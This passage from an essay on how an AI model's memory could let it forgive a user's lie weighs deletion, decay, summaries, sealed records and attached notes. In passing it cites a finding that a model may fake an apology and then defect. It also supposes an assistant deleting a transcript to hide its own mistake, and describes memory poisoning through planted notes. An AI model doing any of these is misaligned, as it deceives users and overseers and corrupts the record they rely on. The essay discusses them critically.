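Only deletion guarantees that the lie will not make the assistant's replies colder, but it also erases the apology and whatever the assistant had learned about checking approvals. The assistant will then trust the user about the new mailing only as it would trust a stranger.

An assistant with a decaying memory lets go of the lie because six months have passed or because nobody has asked about mailings, and neither is a reason to forgive him. It may also lose the apology before the lie, as the first table shows. Decay might still seem the most human treatment. Liu and colleagues, whose agents often cooperated less when they saw more history, describe human forgetting as a way to forgive and adapt.

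A one-sentence summary could preserve what matters, for example "In March he claimed an approval he did not have, and in August he admitted it and apologised." This is close to the gist memory that Caravà and McCarroll recommend. "Unreliable about approvals" is much worse, because it turns one act into a trait and leaves out the apology. If the software deletes the transcript after summarising it, nobody can tell which summary was fairer. An error in the summary might also lead the assistant to forgive him for something he never did, which L'Hote would say is impossible.

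Developers can seal a record by having the software withhold the transcript, or by letting the model see it and instructing the model not to use it. *Reglos* (2026), a design for a personal memory agent, does something like the second. Its prompt lists what the user has asked it to forget and forbids the model to rely on any of it, even if the answer becomes more generic. This puts the forbidden facts in front of the model every time, much as Margalit's judge would fix the evidence in the jurors' minds by ordering them to forget it. Withholding the transcript is more reliable, though the model may still guess at what it can't see, as employers did when they could not ask about convictions. While the transcript is withheld, the assistant isn't forgiving the user in L'Hote's sense, because it can't see the lie.

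The fifth treatment fits the philosophical accounts best. The note might record that the user apologised in August and the assistant accepted, and that the assistant should not raise the lie again or give him worse help because of it. It could add that the assistant should confirm mass mailings with the manager until the end of the year. The software must retrieve the note whenever it retrieves the record of the lie. The assistant then knows what he did and doesn't hold it against him, but still takes a sensible precaution. *Reglos* offers a small precedent, since it uses a prompt to instruct the model not to use a preference marked as no longer true.

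The model still has to read about the lie, so it may write a colder reply despite the note. A developer could measure this by giving the model the same invoice request with both the lie and the note in its context window, with the lie alone, and with neither. If the note works, the quality and tone of the help should be about the same with both as with neither.

The best design probably combines the note with a seal. The software would retrieve neither the lie nor the note for invoices, travel and other ordinary work, because the lie has no bearing on them. It would retrieve both for a mailing that needs approval. The assistant would then be aware of the lie and still forgive the user when the lie matters, and he wouldn't have to hear about it the rest of the time.

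### Users who exploit a fresh start

An agent that lets go of past wrongs is open to abuse. If a user learns that the software deletes records after 30 days without retrieval, he can lie every other month, and each lie will look like his first. Where users control the memory, he can delete the record without waiting. An agent that wrongs other agents could exploit automatic resets even more easily, since *From Apology to Action* found that a model may say it is apologising to repair trust and then defect.

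Jones and Tierney consider a version of this objection for people, that Emma will be less alert to bad treatment if she has forgotten Olivia's comments. They reply that forgiving makes people vulnerable too, and that a victim who has fully forgiven may be no more alert than one who has forgotten. They add that if the forgiveness was justified, the wrongdoer was probably remorseful and is less likely to do it again.

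This reply doesn't work well in the assistant's case. A forgiving assistant can keep checking with the manager, while one that has forgotten the lie has no reason to. With the attached note, the first lie would still count as evidence if the user lied again, and the assistant could reasonably decide to confirm all of his approvals from then on. Someone who relied on being forgiven would gain very little.

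### Who decides what the agent lets go

The user would obviously benefit from deleting the record. The assistant and the company might too, because the transcript also shows that the assistant sent a mass mailing on one employee's word. If the assistant deleted the transcript in the name of forgiveness, it would be hiding its own mistake. The manager, whose approval the user invented, might want the company to keep it. Having the right to forgive the lie does not seem to give anyone the right to destroy other people's evidence of it.

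*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) recommends that both keeping and deleting memories be auditable and, where possible, reversible. Sealing a record or attaching a note can meet this standard, but permanent deletion can't. Notes can also be faked. Attackers sometimes alter an agent's stored data to change how it behaves, which *FSFM* (2026), a proposal for selective forgetting, calls memory poisoning. A dishonest user could plant a note saying that the assistant had forgiven him. The software should therefore record who wrote each note and when, and should not let people write notes that benefit themselves.

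The company can decide how long to check the user's approvals, since it bears the risk. The assistant, if anyone, should decide whether to stop holding the lie against him. It might make sense to let the assistant write that part of the note and give the company control over the transcript. Then neither could erase the wrong alone, and the company couldn't announce that the assistant had forgiven someone when it had not.

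### Whether the forgiveness is the agent's own

An agent built to forgive may seem not to really forgive anyone, because its developer decided in advance. An agent instructed to forgive every user would certainly have this problem. It would drop its objection whatever the user did afterwards, so an apology would make no difference.

But people's dispositions come partly from outside them too. Many learned to forgive from their parents or their religion. Caravà and McCarroll mention believers who consult a religious text to remind themselves that they ought to forgive, and few would say that the forgiveness then belongs to the text. Amanda's attic is also outside her head, but it can support her own forgiveness because she wants to forgive and later thinks again about what her husband did. If a friend emptied her living room while she was out, her bitterness might fade just as much, but that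 alone would not mean she had forgiven her husband.

A developer who arranges an agent's memory is in some ways like this friend. The developer can make forgiveness possible by ensuring that the agent retrieves the apology along with the lie, but the agent would still have to decide whether to accept it. It would help if the agent could turn down an apology, give its reason and note that the matter remained open. Whether it accepted an apology would then depend on what the user had said and done, as it does with a person. If the software instead marked every apology as accepted, even one that the user admitted was a joke, the company would be making the decision, and the result would be closer to a pardon than to forgiveness.
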